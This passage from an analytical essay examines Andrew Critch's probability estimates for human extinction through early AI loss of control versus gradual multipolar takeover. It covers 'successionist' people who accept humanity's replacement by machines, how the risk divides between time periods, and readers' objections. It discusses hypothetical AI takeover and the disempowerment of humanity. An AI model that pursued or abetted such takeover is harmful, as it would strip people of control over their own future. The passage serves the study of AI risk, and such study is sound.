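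The share could also be lower, because some of the 50% may not be AI takeovers. Critch expects the main driver to be people who accept the replacement of humanity by machines, an attitude he calls "successionism". He thinks that between 1% and 10% of people will hold it, and that they will gain power as the economy automates. Some of them want humanity to end, while others care more about their own goals. The AIs may obey them throughout. While those people can still stop the machines, humans have not lost control in the sense used here, even though most of humanity has no say. If such cases made up half of the 50 points and never became takeovers, 25 points would be left for multipolar takeovers, out of a total of 60, or 42%. The adjustments of 10 and 25 points are invented, but they are enough to move the answer from well above half to below it. Neither of Critch's figures includes takeovers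 that leave some humans alive.

Timing makes an even larger difference. Critch places 80% of the early loss-of-control risk (28 points) before 2030 and 80% of the gradual risk (40 points) between 2030 and 2040, with the last humans dying between 2040 and 2050. Early loss of control would therefore account for at least 74% of the risk before 2030 (28 of 38 points), even if all of the remaining gradual risk fell in that period. The gradual route would account for at least 85% of the risk between 2030 and 2040 (40 of 47 points).

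Two of Critch's readers objected to the gradual route. One reader doubted there would be time for it, since technology advanced enough to replace human industry would also make it possible to kill everyone quickly. Critch agreed that extinction by 2035 would probably come from a loss of control, but his forecast runs to 2050. The other pointed out that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. On this view, the difficulty lies in recognising the danger and agreeing on a remedy, and AI could help with both. This seems a good reason to doubt a figure as high as 50%, though people have often failed to act together against dangers that nearly all of them wanted to avoid.

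A third commenter gave lower probabilities than Critch but, like him, saw no strong reason to think early loss of control is the larger of the two risks.
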